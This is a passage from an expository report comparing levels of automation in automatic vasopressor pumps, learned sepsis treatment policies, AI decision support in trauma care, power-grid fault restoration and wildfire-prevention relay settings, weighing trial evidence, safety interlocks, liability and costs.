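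Here u is the infusion rate and e is the error, the target pressure minus the measured one. The first term responds to how far the pressure is from the target now. The second adds up the error over time, so the dose keeps rising in a patient who responds poorly to the drug. The third responds to how fast the error is changing and lowers the infusion rate as the pressure approaches the target. The constants Kp, Ki and Kd set the weight of each term.

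Sriram and colleagues used multipliers of 0.3, 0.014 and 0.01 for the three terms in a computer simulation. If the pressure has stayed 10 mmHg too low for 60 simulated seconds, the first term is 0.3 × 10 = 3, the second is 0.014 × 10 × 60 = 8.4, and the third is zero because the error is not changing. Most of the dose therefore comes from the accumulated error.

The running sum in the second term can be dangerous. If the pump is already at its maximum rate and the pressure is still low, the sum keeps growing although the pump cannot deliver any more. When the patient responds, the controller keeps giving a high dose until the sum has run down again. Designers therefore stop the sum from growing while the pump is at its maximum rate. They also cap the total dose, the size of each change and how often the rate can change.

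More elaborate rules can control blood pressure less accurately. Felippe and colleagues describe a system that used simple rules to choose between two drugs for women having caesarean sections. Its successor also measured how fast the pressure was falling and sped up the injection accordingly. The typical distance from the target pressure rose from 9.5% to 13.1%, apparently because the new rule overreacted to noise in the finger cuff's signal.

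If the blood-pressure signal disappears, the controller can reuse the last reading for a few seconds, but then it has to sound an alarm and switch to a fallback. No fallback is really safe for vasopressors. Stopping the drug could let the patient's pressure collapse within minutes, and a fixed rate, the kind of fallback the FDA describes, suits the patient less as time passes. The fallback mainly gives a nurse time to reach the bed. The connection to the pump can also fail, as it did in two of the studies that Felippe and colleagues reviewed.

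### Advice, confirmation and override

The same control rule can run in three designs. In the first, the software only advises, and a clinician sets the pump (level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale). In the second, the software prepares the change, and the pump acts only after a clinician confirms it (level 5, in the loop). In the third, the pump changes the dose by itself, and a clinician can override it (about level 7, on the loop). *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* (Avital, Snider and colleagues, 2022) points out that the algorithms can be nearly identical, and that removing the approval step turns the second design into the third.

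Requiring staff to confirm every change brings back much of the delay that the pump was meant to remove. A nurse who has to approve a small change every few minutes may also stop thinking about each one. Merouani and colleagues therefore required approval only for changes large enough to suggest that something new was wrong. Their pump could raise or lower the rate by up to 20% on its own. If two such steps in a row added up to more than 40%, and the patient was on more than 1 mg an hour, an alarm sounded and a clinician had to examine the patient and accept or refuse the change.

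The level of automation can also vary by treatment. In a trial of 38 surgical patients, Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted Individualized Hemodynamic Management*, combined automatic norepinephrine with software that only advised on fluids. A good reason for this split is that excess fluid is harder to reverse than norepinephrine. An unnecessary litre may stay in the body for hours or days and collect in the lungs.

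### Trials in patients

Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues found only six randomised trials of automatic vasopressor pumps outside childbirth, with 215 patients in total. In the five trials that measured time in the target range (176 patients), the pumps kept blood pressure there for 34 percentage points more of the time than staff did by hand (95% confidence interval 20 to 47). Time with low pressure fell by 18 points (8 to 29). Time with high pressure fell by 10 points, but the confidence interval included zero.

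Felippe and colleagues report that PID pumps used in major surgery and critical care kept blood pressure in range 80–97% of the time. Pressure was low less than 2% of the time, compared with 12–26% under manual control. *Systolic Arterial Pressure Control Using an Automated Closed-Loop System for Vasopressor Infusion*, a study of 12 surgical patients, found that pressure was in range 92.4% of the time and below range 1.8% of the time, but it had no control group.

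These effects are large, so even five small trials make it likely that the pumps hold pressure better. Whether patients benefit is unknown. The meta-analysis found no difference in total norepinephrine dose or adverse events, and none of the trials that reported time in intensive care found that it differed. But the meta-analysis had little chance of detecting a difference. For major adverse events, the relative risk it predicts for a future trial ranges from 0 to about 1,607.

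Most of the trials were also short. Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues class all five as perioperative, although in three the pump ran in an intensive care unit, for two to four hours. For instance, *Tight control of mean arterial pressure using a closed loop system* (Coeckelenbergh, Soucy-Proulx and Van der Linden, 2024) tested two hours of automatic control in 53 patients after high-risk abdominal surgery. A pump that works for two hours with researchers in the room may not do as well over three nights on a busy unit.

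The longest test was Merouani and colleagues' trial of an automatic pump for weaning patients off norepinephrine. It involved 39 patients with septic shock, which is shock caused by an infection. Patients on the pump needed the drug for a median of 28.5 hours, compared with 57.5 hours for those whose doctors decided when to reduce it, and received less than half as much. Death rates were almost identical, at 7 of 19 and 7 of 20 respectively.

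Patients treated with the machine spent half as long on a powerful drug, but the unit had no protocol for nurses to reduce the dose. Patients in the control group may simply have had to wait for a doctor to do it. As with the ventilators in ACTiVE, a written protocol might have achieved much of the same gain without the machine.

### Wholly automated care in pigs and dogs

Some researchers have automated several treatments at once, so far in animals. Klingert, Peter and colleagues (2018), in *Fully automated life support*, kept three healthy, anaesthetised pigs under automatic care for 72 hours each. Five linked controllers managed blood sugar, calcium, acidity, carbon dioxide and fluids. People still turned the pigs and cleared their airways, but nobody adjusted the controlled settings.

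Sugar and carbon dioxide were in the normal range in 98% of measurements, acidity in 89% and calcium in 73%. All three pigs survived until the researchers killed them as planned, and their organs showed no damage. The experiment showed that the controllers could run together without interfering with one another, but the pigs had not been ill and received no vasopressors, so this was a much easier test than treating shock.

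The pigs' position also affected the results of the system's fluid test. To judge whether a pig needed fluid, the system briefly raised the pressure in the pig's lungs and measured how much its blood pressure changed. The test repeatedly indicated a need for more fluid when the pigs lay on their backs, but mostly did not when they lay on their sides. Either the pigs' need for fluid changed with position or the test's accuracy did, and the controller could not determine which.

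Patel and colleagues attempted the harder task. They drained about 30% of each pig's blood, blocked its main artery with a balloon for 30 minutes and then returned the blood. For the next 255 minutes, software adjusted norepinephrine and fluid, with a target pressure of 60 to 70 mmHg. If the pressure was moderately low, the software gave a test dose of fluid over two minutes. If the pressure then rose by at least 5 mmHg, the software favoured more fluid. Otherwise it favoured norepinephrine.

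In five pigs, blood pressure was in range for a median of 76.9% of the time. It was low almost half the time in the first hour, but only about 1% of the time after that.

The experiment started with eight pigs. The researchers excluded one because of an error in the pump rates. Another died early, after mistakes in inflicting the injury that may have made the injury worse. A third died suddenly during the automated care, and the cause is unclear. The researchers had planned to exclude animals that died early, but this means the 76.9% is based only on survivors.

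With two deaths among eight animals, the experiment cannot show whether the software is safe. The deaths do not prove that the software was at fault, because the injury was severe and there was no control group to show how many pigs would have died under a human team. But nobody can rule out the software as a cause of the third death.

The amount of fluid the software gave deserves as much attention as the deaths. The software intervened about 8.5 times an hour, and about 61% of the interventions were fluid doses of 5 ml per kilogram. A 70 kg pig would therefore receive roughly 22 doses of 350 ml, or well over 7 litres, in just over four hours. The score measured only blood pressure, so a controller could score well while giving more fluid than the animal could tolerate in the long run.

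Two experiments from 2026 had different results. Sriram and colleagues' controller reached the target blood pressure within five simulated minutes in 95% of simulated runs. In anaesthetised pigs, it held the target only 57% of the time with norepinephrine and never settled, though the pigs were undergoing surgery at the same time. Sasaki, Uemura and colleagues (2026), in *Automated hemodynamic resuscitation system for computer-controlled norepinephrine, vasopressin, and fluid therapy*, gave eight dogs a bacterial toxin that lowered their pressure to about 52 mmHg. Their system raised it above 65 mmHg within five minutes and automatically started a second vasopressor, vasopressin, when the norepinephrine dose passed a fixed threshold. But the researchers had opened the dogs' chests to fit a flow sensor around the main artery, which they used to calibrate the system.

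### The AI Clinician and its successors

All these controllers apply rules that people wrote. The "AI Clinician", which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2018, instead learned its own policy for treating sepsis, the life-threatening reaction to infection that can lead to septic shock. It used reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions tend to lead to the best final reward. The program learned from 17,083 intensive care admissions at one American hospital. It divided each stay into four-hour blocks and sorted patients into 750 states using 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. In each block it could choose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. It received a reward if the patient was alive after 90 days and a penalty if not.

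The researchers then tested the policy on 79,073 admissions to other hospitals. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. But the program had not treated anybody, so this was an estimate, based on past records, of what would have happened if it had.

Such estimates can easily be wrong, partly because the software may not have had access to everything that influenced the doctors. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), which several of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote, raises this issue. If a doctor gives more vasopressor because a patient's skin looks mottled, and nobody records this, the data will show high doses followed by deaths. The software may then rate the high doses as harmful. Patients who happened to get the recommended dose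 may also have been easier to treat.

The same guidelines include a check on how much usable data is left. Researchers who judge a new policy on old records rely mainly on patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done. If doctors agree with the policy half the time, only one patient in 1,024 will have had the recommended treatment throughout ten four-hour blocks, leaving about 77 of the 79,073. The blocks are also coarse, since a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover several times in four hours.

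*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, a 2025 study in *JAMA* by Kalimouttou and colleagues, addressed a narrower question. It used reinforcement learning only to decide when to add vasopressin to norepinephrine. The resulting rule would have started vasopressin at a lower dose of norepinephrine than doctors did, and in 87% of patients rather than 31%. Patients whose treatment matched the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Because the rule covers one decision rather than a choice among 25 options every four hours, far more past patients match it. But the study used past records, so hidden differences between patients could still explain the result.

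A prospective trial can settle such a question if chance, rather than the doctor's judgement, decides who gets which treatment. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes a trial that comes close, although it does not test any AI. It randomly assigns hospitals to encourage adding vasopressin once norepinephrine reaches either a low dose (0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute) or a higher one (0.4). The main outcome is death within 28 days. If the lower threshold saves lives, that will support the direction of the learned rule, and hospitals may then be able to follow a single dose threshold on a chart without any software.

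### AI advice in trauma resuscitation

Good advice also has to change what clinicians do. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 35 clinicians from six American health systems. Each went through 12 simulated cases based on real injured children. For each case, they listened to a report of about 90 seconds, then had another 30 seconds to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or other urgent treatment.

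In three of the cases they had no AI support. In another three, a display collected the findings as they came in and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same display also gave risk estimates and recommendations once the report had finished. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its errors, and deliberately made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

Clinicians were more likely to decide correctly with information and recommendations than with no support (odds ratio 1.80, 95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). Information alone made no significant difference (1.26, 0.79 to 1.98). The two displays did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment did not show that adding recommendations is better than showing information alone. Neither display slowed the clinicians down.

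It is doubtful whether the recommendations themselves produced the gain. In about a third of decisions, the clinician answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. Even among final answers given during the report, when the displays were still identical, 64% were right in the cases with recommendations and 55% in the cases with information only. The researchers also found no sign that correct recommendations led to better decisions than incorrect ones. Chance differences between the cases may explain part of the result.

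There was little evidence of automation bias in this study. Clinicians saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions and switched to a wrong answer in only two of them. They were trained specialists who knew the system could make mistakes, and 12 said they ignored its recommendations altogether. One junior surgeon said that going against the AI might be more frightening in a real emergency.

### Who is liable when the machine is wrong

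Several clinicians in the study feared legal trouble if they rejected a recommendation and the patient did badly, particularly if the hospital kept a record of the recommendation. Most places do not yet have special legal rules for this. In a negligence case, American courts mainly ask whether the doctor gave the care that a reasonably competent colleague would have given and, if not, whether that failure injured the patient. A doctor's decision to follow or reject a machine's advice does not by itself settle whether the doctor was negligent.

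In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen consider an AI that recommends an unusually high dose. A doctor who follows the advice and harms the patient may be liable, because the dose departed from standard care. A doctor who rejects it and gives the usual dose is probably not liable, even if the higher dose would have been better for the patient. The law therefore encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, and discourages them from following advice that might improve on current practice. This could change if using such a system becomes part of standard care.

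Juries may see it somewhat differently. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave about 2,000 American adults descriptions of a doctor who had harmed a patient after receiving AI advice. Accepting the advice reduced the doctor's risk of being found liable when the AI had recommended standard care, but rejecting it gave no similar protection when the AI had recommended something unusual. The clinicians' fear of being blamed for disagreeing therefore has some basis.

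When a pump doses automatically, the clinician has no single decision to accept or reject, so a claim against the clinician would have to concern the choice of patient, the target, the supervision or the response to an alarm. The hospital may be responsible for its staff, their training and the maintenance of the pump. A claim against the manufacturer would concern a defect in the design, the software or the warnings. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, so an injured patient can claim for a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

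A dose that a clinician has to confirm is the most awkward case. Signing for it makes the clinician look responsible for any error, but someone who had a few seconds and couldn't see the calculation may not have been able to find the mistake. Hospitals that want confirmation to be a real check need to give staff enough time and information to recognize a wrong dose and refuse it.

### Why the dose comes before the choice of treatment

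A pump that adjusts norepinephrine works toward a single blood-pressure target. The effect of each adjustment is measurable within minutes, and the pump can correct most of its errors just as fast. Engineers need only an afternoon to measure how well it performs. Choosing the treatment means deciding what is wrong with the patient, which target is right and whether to give fluid, a drug or an operation. The result may not be known for weeks, and nobody can observe what the alternative would have done.

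*Decision Support in the Context of a Complex Decision Situation* distinguishes uncertainty, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where they are not. Software handles uncertainty well, but treatment choices also involve a lot of ambiguity, including unusual symptoms, conflicting test results and patients who disagree about which risks are worth taking. In a series of studies on nausea after surgery, doctors did not follow the software's recommendations for 34% of patients, and it was unclear whether they had good reasons or just could not tell if the advice was right.

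In the systems now in development, people still set the targets and thresholds. Avital and colleagues graded ten systems for giving fluids by whether people or software set the target and chose the therapy, and none of the software set its own target. Sasaki and colleagues' system for dogs could start a second drug, but only at a threshold its designers had fixed, 1.0 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. The VASSPR trial is comparing thresholds of 0.1 and 0.4 in people. A pump could apply any of these thresholds correctly, but doctors would still need the trial to find out which one to use.

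## Restoring power after a fault on a distribution line

A short circuit on a power line leaves much less time to act than a fall in blood pressure. If a branch lands across two wires, the current can jump to many times its normal level and, within seconds, melt the wires, ruin a transformer or start a fire. No operator could react in time, so utilities automated the first response long before they had computers. Choosing how much to automate is harder for the minutes that follow, when the equipment is safe but customers have no power and somebody may be standing next to a broken wire.

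These faults mostly happen on the distribution network, the lower-voltage lines that carry electricity from substations to customers. A feeder is one of these lines with its branches, and it often serves a thousand or more homes and businesses.

### One fault, step by step

Suppose a tree falls across a distribution line. A protective relay at the substation measures the current and, when it passes a set limit, signals a circuit breaker to open. This takes about a tenth of a second for a severe fault and perhaps a second for a weaker one. An engineer chose the limit in advance, and the relay acts on it without human approval. Relays miss some faults. A broken wire on dry ground may draw less current than a few air conditioners, and then it stays live until someone reports it.

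Next, a recloser, a switch that opens like a breaker and then closes by itself, reconnects the line, typically after half a second to a few seconds. Reconnecting is worthwhile because most faults on overhead lines are brief, such as when two wires swing together in the wind. If the fault has gone, customers notice only a flicker. If the tree is still there, the recloser opens again, waits longer and tries once or twice more before locking open. It follows its settings without human approval, and the whole sequence usually takes less than a minute. Every failed attempt sends a large current through the fault again, so utilities limit the number of attempts and change the settings in fire weather.

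The whole feeder is now dead, although the tree has damaged only part of it. Suppose switches divide the feeder into three sections. Section A is nearest the substation, the tree is on section B, and section C ends at an open switch that could connect it to a neighbouring feeder. Opening the switches at both ends of B isolates the damage. The substation can then supply A again, and closing the open switch at the end of C lets the neighbouring feeder supply C. Only the customers on B have to wait for the repair.

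Without automation, a crew first has to find the fault. This takes perhaps 45 to 60 minutes, or 20–30% of the whole outage, according to *The Many Faces of FLISR*, an article in the trade magazine *T&D World*. *Integrating a Fault Location Isolation and Restoration System*, from NEMA, the American association of electrical manufacturers, gives a range of 20 minutes to several hours for finding the fault and restoring power. The crew reports what it finds, and a control room operator decides which switches to open and close. People do the repair, which can take hours, no matter how automated the rest of the system is.

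### Software that reroutes the power

Fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR) software uses sensors to find the fault and operates switches remotely. Smith, Dean and colleagues describe a system at the utility in Huntsville, Alabama, in which the software acts after the protective devices have operated. Oracle's *Fault Location, Isolation and Service Restoration (FLISR)*, the documentation for one such program, lists the steps in order.

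The program first checks that the recloser has locked open. Then it reads the fault indicators along the feeder, which register whether a very large current has passed. The fault lies between the last indicator that registered the current and the first one that did not. Next, the program uses the load just before the fault to calculate whether the neighbouring feeder can carry the extra customers. If that feeder has 3 megawatts to spare and section C was using 4, connecting all of C could overload the feeder and black out both. Finally, the program lists the switches to open and close.

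In the fully automatic mode, the program carries out the list and a person can at most watch, which is about level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. In the other mode, the program proposes the list and an operator has to approve it (level 5, in the loop). The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014) gives typical times of less than a minute for the automatic mode and five minutes or more with approval. Both modes follow fixed rules, unlike the newer AI assistants for operators.

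Operators at NSTAR, a utility serving the Boston area, used to plan and control the switching themselves. The company then tested the software in approval mode on all 166 of its restoration loops, with an operator approving each plan, before moving the loops to full automation in 2013. This trial period was sensible because every plan that an operator approves or rejects is evidence of how the software would have done alone.

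### Results from American utilities

The Department of Energy's evaluation covers five utilities that received federal grants for smart-grid equipment. They reported using the software 266 times between April 2013 and March 2014. Trees and other vegetation caused a quarter of the outages, and equipment failures caused another 18%.

| | Fully automatic | Approved by an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Customers interrupted, estimate without the software | 231,799 | 230,388 |
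| Customers interrupted, actual | 104,781 | 148,917 |
| Reduction | 55% | 35% |
| Customer-minutes lost, estimate without the software | 20.7 million | 15.0 million |
| Customer-minutes lost, actual | 9.8 million | 7.9 million |
| Reduction | 53% | 47% |

Much of the large gap in customers interrupted probably comes from the way utilities count. The industry counts an interruption as sustained only if it lasts five minutes or longer, so a customer whose power returns after four minutes is left out of the figures. Operator approval takes about five minutes, which can push an interruption over that threshold. By minutes lost, a fairer measure, the automatic mode is only six percentage points ahead. Utilities still have a reason to care about the threshold, because many states tie financial incentives to these statistics.

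Even the six-point difference may not be due to the mode. Of the five companies, only CenterPoint Energy in Houston required approval throughout, and NSTAR stopped requiring it during the project, so the comparison is largely between different cities and feeders. The baseline is also an estimate of what would have happened without the software. The department's headline totals are less reliable than its percentages. It reports about 270,000 fewer customers interrupted and 38 million fewer minutes lost, but its tables add up to about 208,000 customers and 18 million minutes.

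EPB, the electric utility in Chattanooga, Tennessee, installed 1,200 automatic switches and sensors on 171 feeders serving about 174,000 customers. UT-Battelle's *ICE Calculator Case Study Overview* (2015), adapted from an analysis by Oak Ridge National Laboratory and EPB, reports that the switching routinely takes one to two seconds. Excluding severe storms, the average customer's time without power fell from 112 minutes a year in 2010 to 61.8 in 2015, and the number of interruptions fell from 1.42 to 0.69. Other changes over those five years may have helped, but a drop of about half is hard to explain without the switches. The remaining interruptions were longer on average (90 minutes, up from 79) because automation most easily eliminates short ones.

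A storm in July 2012 was a harder test, hitting 56 of Chattanooga's feeders when ten switching crews were available. At three crew-hours per feeder, switching by hand would have taken 16.8 hours. Instead, about 41,000 customers had their power back within five minutes. On some feeders the automatic restoration failed, and a dispatcher restored power remotely in two or three minutes. EPRI, the research institute of the American electricity industry, also finds that keeping automated restoration working speeds up recovery in storms from minor to major.

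More recent figures come mainly from the companies themselves. T&D World reports that Duke Energy Florida's automatic system covered 82% of its customers in 2025 and prevented more than 280,000 extended outages that year. That is about one for every six customers covered, so most would not have noticed a difference in a given year.

CenterPoint Energy has moved towards full automation since the federal study. After testing it on a few substations and feeders, the company intended to extend it to more. In 2024 it announced 350 more remotely controlled switches and 4,500 smaller automatic devices for a "self-healing system", along with 25,000 stronger poles and tree-trimming along 4,000 miles of line. According to T&D World's *CenterPoint Energy Reports 2025 Progress on Greater Houston Grid Resiliency Efforts*, the whole programme cut customers' outages by over 100 million minutes in 2025.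 That total doesn't show how much the automation contributed, since tree-trimming also prevents outages.

### Why closing a switch is more dangerous than opening one

Opening the wrong switch is usually easy to correct. But if a switch closes while somebody is touching the wire, the current can kill them before anyone can reopen it. Distribution automation therefore needs stricter rules for closing switches than for opening them.

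Suppose a car hits a pole and a wire lands on its roof. The relay cuts the power, and a recloser may restore it several times while the driver is trying to get out. The recloser measures current and voltage but cannot detect a person. An operator may know about the crash because the police have called or a crew has radioed in. However, these reports often take longer to arrive than the few minutes an operator spends deciding whether to restore power, so requiring approval protects the driver only some of the time.

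Wrong network data create a different danger. Restoration software relies on a map of which wires connect to which switches. If a crew moved a connection last month and nobody updated the map, the program may isolate the wrong section and then send power into the damaged one from the far side. An operator using the same map would probably approve the same mistake. To prevent this, utilities need to keep the map correct and test the program against it. Standard templates don't remove this work. Southern Company, one of the utilities in the federal study, needed 20 templates for its feeders, but the vendors had offered two or three. Its subsidiary Georgia Power built a simulator to test switching plans without field trials.

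Rooftop solar panels and home batteries can keep a line live after the substation has disconnected it. The American standard for connecting them, IEEE 1547, gives their electronics two seconds to detect the disconnection and stop supplying the line. A recloser that reconnects the line after half a second may therefore join the grid to a line that solar panels are still feeding, and the mismatch between the two supplies can damage equipment. Portable generators are more dangerous because they may have no such protection. If a householder plugs one into a wall socket, the street transformer works in reverse and can raise 240 volts to more than 7,000 on a wire that the crew believes is dead.

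Solar power can also make the software's overload check inaccurate. If homes on section C use 3 megawatts at noon and their panels supply 1, the sensors show a load of only 2. After an outage the panels usually stay off for about five minutes, so the neighbouring feeder has to carry all 3.

Unreliable communications also limit automation. The utilities in the federal study found that their radio and data links had to be more resilient than the power lines, because the switches need instructions when the lines are down. In several places, NSTAR's radio network did not reach the new switches. Battery failures were among the most common maintenance problems. When a link fails, a safe system leaves the switches as they are and hands the job to an operator, then to a crew if the operator cannot operate them remotely. Customers wait longer for power, but this avoids energizing a line whose condition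 is unknown.

### Permits and blocked reclosing

Once a crew starts work, utilities no longer rely on the software to judge whether a line is safe. The crew leader asks the control room for a permit to work on a named section. The operator opens every switch that could feed it, blocks automatic and remote closing so that no program can restore power through the section, and attaches a tag to each control. US workplace safety rules require employers to disable the automatic or remote control of those switches wherever their design allows.

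The crew tests the wires for voltage itself rather than relying on the operator's word that the line is dead, then connects them to one another and to the ground with heavy cables. If somebody closes the wrong switch, or a generator in a garage feeds the line, most of the current will flow through the cables rather than a worker's body, and a fault current from the grid will trip the breaker. If several crews are working on the same section, each needs its own permit. The operator may remove the tags and restore the power only after every crew leader has reported that the workers are clear and the cables are off.

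Crews do some work on live wires with insulated tools, to spare customers an outage. Before starting, the crew asks the operator to block reclosing. The line stays on, but if a fault occurs, the breaker opens once and stays open, which gives the crew a chance to free an injured colleague without a second shock. Utilities accept that customers may lose power for longer after a fault that would have cleared by itself.

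The level of automation on a feeder changes during an outage. In the first minute, the software can switch quickly because repair crews have not arrived, though a bystander may already be near the wire. An hour later, the same command could kill a lineworker repairing the line. Full automation is safe only if the utility reliably switches it off when people begin work, which depends on a phone call, a tag and a worker who tests the wire.

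### What an avoided outage is worth

Automatic switching is expensive, and a utility has to show that the outage time it saves is worth the money. Chattanooga's planners compared it with burying lines, cutting back more trees and keeping animals off the equipment, and found that automatic switching had the lowest cost per customer-minute of outage avoided.

The next decision was how many switches to buy. If customers and faults are spread evenly over a feeder with n sections, a fault leaves 1/n of the customers without power until the repair. Dividing an undivided feeder into two sections therefore keeps the power on for half of the customers. Going from six sections to seven keeps it on for only another 2.4% (1/6 − 1/7), for about the same price per switch. Chattanooga installed an average of seven automatic switches per feeder.

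American utilities often use the Interruption Cost Estimate (ICE) Calculator from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to estimate what outages cost. The calculator is based on surveys, which Larsen (2025) describes in *ICE Calculator 2.0*. Researchers ask households what they would pay for a backup service that would spare them a particular outage. Businesses add up lost production and extra costs, such as restarting machines, and subtract savings, such as unpaid wages. Larsen, Carney and Eto (2026), in *ICE Calculator 2*, put the average cost of a two-hour outage at $10.91 for a household and $3,571 for a business. An outage of up to five minutes costs a household $1.83 and a business $548 on average.

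These figures allow a rough calculation for the feeder with the fallen tree, assuming that it serves 1,200 homes and 60 average businesses, spread evenly over the three sections, and that the repair takes two hours. Without automation, all customers wait two hours for power. Automation restores power to the other two sections within a minute, so only customers in section B wait for the repair.

| | No automation | Automatic switching |
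|---|---|---|
| 400 homes on section B | $4,364 | $4,364 |
| 800 homes on sections A and C | $8,728 | $1,464 |
| 20 businesses on section B | $71,420 | $71,420 |
| 40 businesses on sections A and C | $142,840 | $21,920 |
| Total cost of the outage | $227,352 | $99,168 |

The switches save about $128,000 per fault, though this estimate is somewhat high because a crew without automation would often reconnect A and C before finishing the repair.

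For the cost side, Chattanooga spent $48.4 million on 1,400 automatic switches, counting 200 on its higher-voltage distribution lines. That is about $35,000 each with installation and software, or nearly $50,000 at today's prices. Three switches would come to $150,000. Spread over 20 years at the 9.7% cost of capital that UT-Battelle used, this is about $17,000 a year:

annual cost = 150,000 × 0.097 / (1 − 1.097⁻²⁰) ≈ 17,300

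Chattanooga's price left out the fibre-optic network, which the utility already owned. Allowing a further $3,000 for radio links, batteries and software updates brings the total to about $20,000 a year. The investment pays for itself if such a fault happens more than about once every six years. A utility that had to build a communications network would break even only if faults were more frequent or the expense were spread over many feeders.

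If all 1,260 customers were households, automating the feeder would save only about $7,600 per fault and would need between two and three such faults a year to break even. Almost all of the measured benefit goes to businesses, which raises the question of who should pay.

In *Direct Testimony and Attachments of Ben Havumaki*, Havumaki (2022) told Minnesota's utility regulator, on behalf of the state's Commerce Department, that households would have paid 66–71% of the cost of the automation under Xcel Energy's plan and received about 2.5% of the benefit. He recommended charging 97% of the cost to commercial and industrial customers. He also recommended that Xcel start with the feeders where each device would save the most, and that it recover part of the cost only if it met performance targets. The last proposal would be a good way to assign responsibility, since the company that forecasts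 the benefits would lose money if they did not appear.

Chattanooga's results show the same pattern, but they are not independent evidence because they come from an earlier version of the same calculator. Automation there cost $5.6 million a year and saved customers an estimated $26.8 million, of which about $0.6 million went to households. In the 2012 storm, however, households accounted for 89% of the outages avoided. Automation therefore mainly helps businesses when the benefit is measured in money, but mainly helps households when it is measured by the number of customers who keep their power.

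The dollar figures deserve some suspicion. Only 7.5% of the households and 4% of the businesses contacted gave usable answers. Utilities paid for the surveys and may use the results to justify spending. How much a household would pay to avoid an outage also depends on its income, so the calculator can rank a rich street above a poor one. Larsen notes that the calculator can now express costs relative to income, which may change where investment seems most needed. The 2026 version also takes serious health conditions into account, but a survey answer is still a poor measure of what an outage means to someone on a ventilator at home.

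### What it costs to wait for an operator

If operator approval on the same feeder adds five minutes to the outage for the 840 customers on sections A and C, they lose 4,200 customer-minutes of power, compared with the roughly 100,000 that the switching saves. This reduces the benefit by about 4%, close to the small gap in the federal study. For a single fault on a calm day, that is a small loss, and it is worth accepting while the software is new or the network map is in doubt.

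Operator approval is slowest and least reliable during storms, when customers need power most. If one operator had to spend five minutes reviewing the plan for each of Chattanooga's 56 feeders, the last feeder would wait more than four and a half hours. The operator would also tire, and would probably stop examining the plans long before the end.

Operators are better used to keep the automation off lines where it could hurt somebody. That means blocking it on a feeder when a crew asks for a permit, when the police report a wire on a car, or when the network map is known to be wrong. On the remaining feeders, a well-tested program can restore power without an operator's approval.

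## Cutting power to prevent wildfires

A power line fault usually harms only people who lose their supply or are close to the wire. On a dry, windy day it can also start a fire that burns thousands of hectares, so utilities change how much they automate. In wet weather, a recloser cuts the power after a fault and restores it automatically. In fire weather, a utility may cut the power faster after a fault but have a crew inspect the line before restoring it. The utility may also cut the power before a fault occurs, a decision that people make using weather forecasts.

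### How a line starts a fire

If a live wire breaks or touches a tree, current can jump through the air as an electric arc. *Electricity-caused fire*, from the Victorian Bushfires Royal Commission's inquiry into the fires of 7 February 2009 in Victoria, Australia, explains that an arc throws out plasma at about 5,000°C, which dries nearby vegetation and, if the arc lasts long enough, sets it alight. Very large currents can also melt fittings at the top of a pole, so that hot metal falls to the ground.

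The energy released in an arc is roughly proportional to the current multiplied by the time it flows (I × t). Shortening the time is more effective than reducing the current, because most protective devices react more slowly to a smaller current, which offsets some of the benefit.

Reclosing can give a broken wire more time to arc. At Kilmore East, an old wire broke and a recloser switched the power back on three times. The wire arced for 3.6 seconds in total, compared with 0.2 seconds without reclosing. The fire killed 119 people, and according to expert evidence it probably would not have started without the reclosing.

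Reclosing also does less good in fire weather, because strong winds bring down trees and wires, causing lasting faults. In an ordinary year, at least 70% of faults clear by themselves, so for every 100 faults, reclosing would spare customers about 70 outages and send current into about 30 lasting faults. On 7 February 2009, only 32% cleared by themselves on the main lines of SP AusNet, one of the state's two big rural utilities. At that rate, reclosing would spare customers about 32 outages and send current into about 68 lasting faults.

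### Relays that cut the power sooner

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies much of northern and central California, began testing more sensitive relay settings in 2021. Ordinary settings often include a short delay, so that a fuse near the fault can blow first and only a few customers lose power. PG&E's fast-trip settings remove most of that delay. The line loses power within about a tenth of a second, but a branch touching a side line can black out a much larger area.

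The settings now cover 46,000 miles of distribution line and about 2 million customers, according to Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026). The firm monitors PG&E under an arrangement that resulted from the utility's bankruptcy. Once a day, PG&E checks the fire risk and decides where to turn the settings on for the next 24 hours. The relays then act without human involvement, at level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

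A crew then normally inspects the line before anyone restores power. This is safer than automatic reclosing, but people also make mistakes. Filsinger Energy Partners reviewed 39 ignitions from 2025, five of which happened when somebody re-energised a line that still had a fault after contact with vegetation.

PG&E is testing even faster settings on ten circuits, for use only in the most dangerous weather. They reduce the total time to clear a fault from nine cycles of the alternating current to four, or from 0.15 seconds to 0.07. Arc energy is proportional to time, so this should reduce it by up to 55%. The case for the test is based on 20 ignitions between 2022 and 2025, 11 of which followed delays of more than 60 milliseconds. This is weak evidence without a count of how many lines ran at each delay, so a trial makes more sense than an immediate rollout.

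Some broken wires draw too little current to trip even a sensitive relay. PG&E has therefore added software to about 2,000 devices to detect the electrical pattern of an arc and cut the power. The software caused 217 outages in 2025. PG&E's investigations found that 45 of them had probably prevented an ignition, while the rest, nearly four in five, had no known fire benefit.

### Deciding on a shutoff from a forecast

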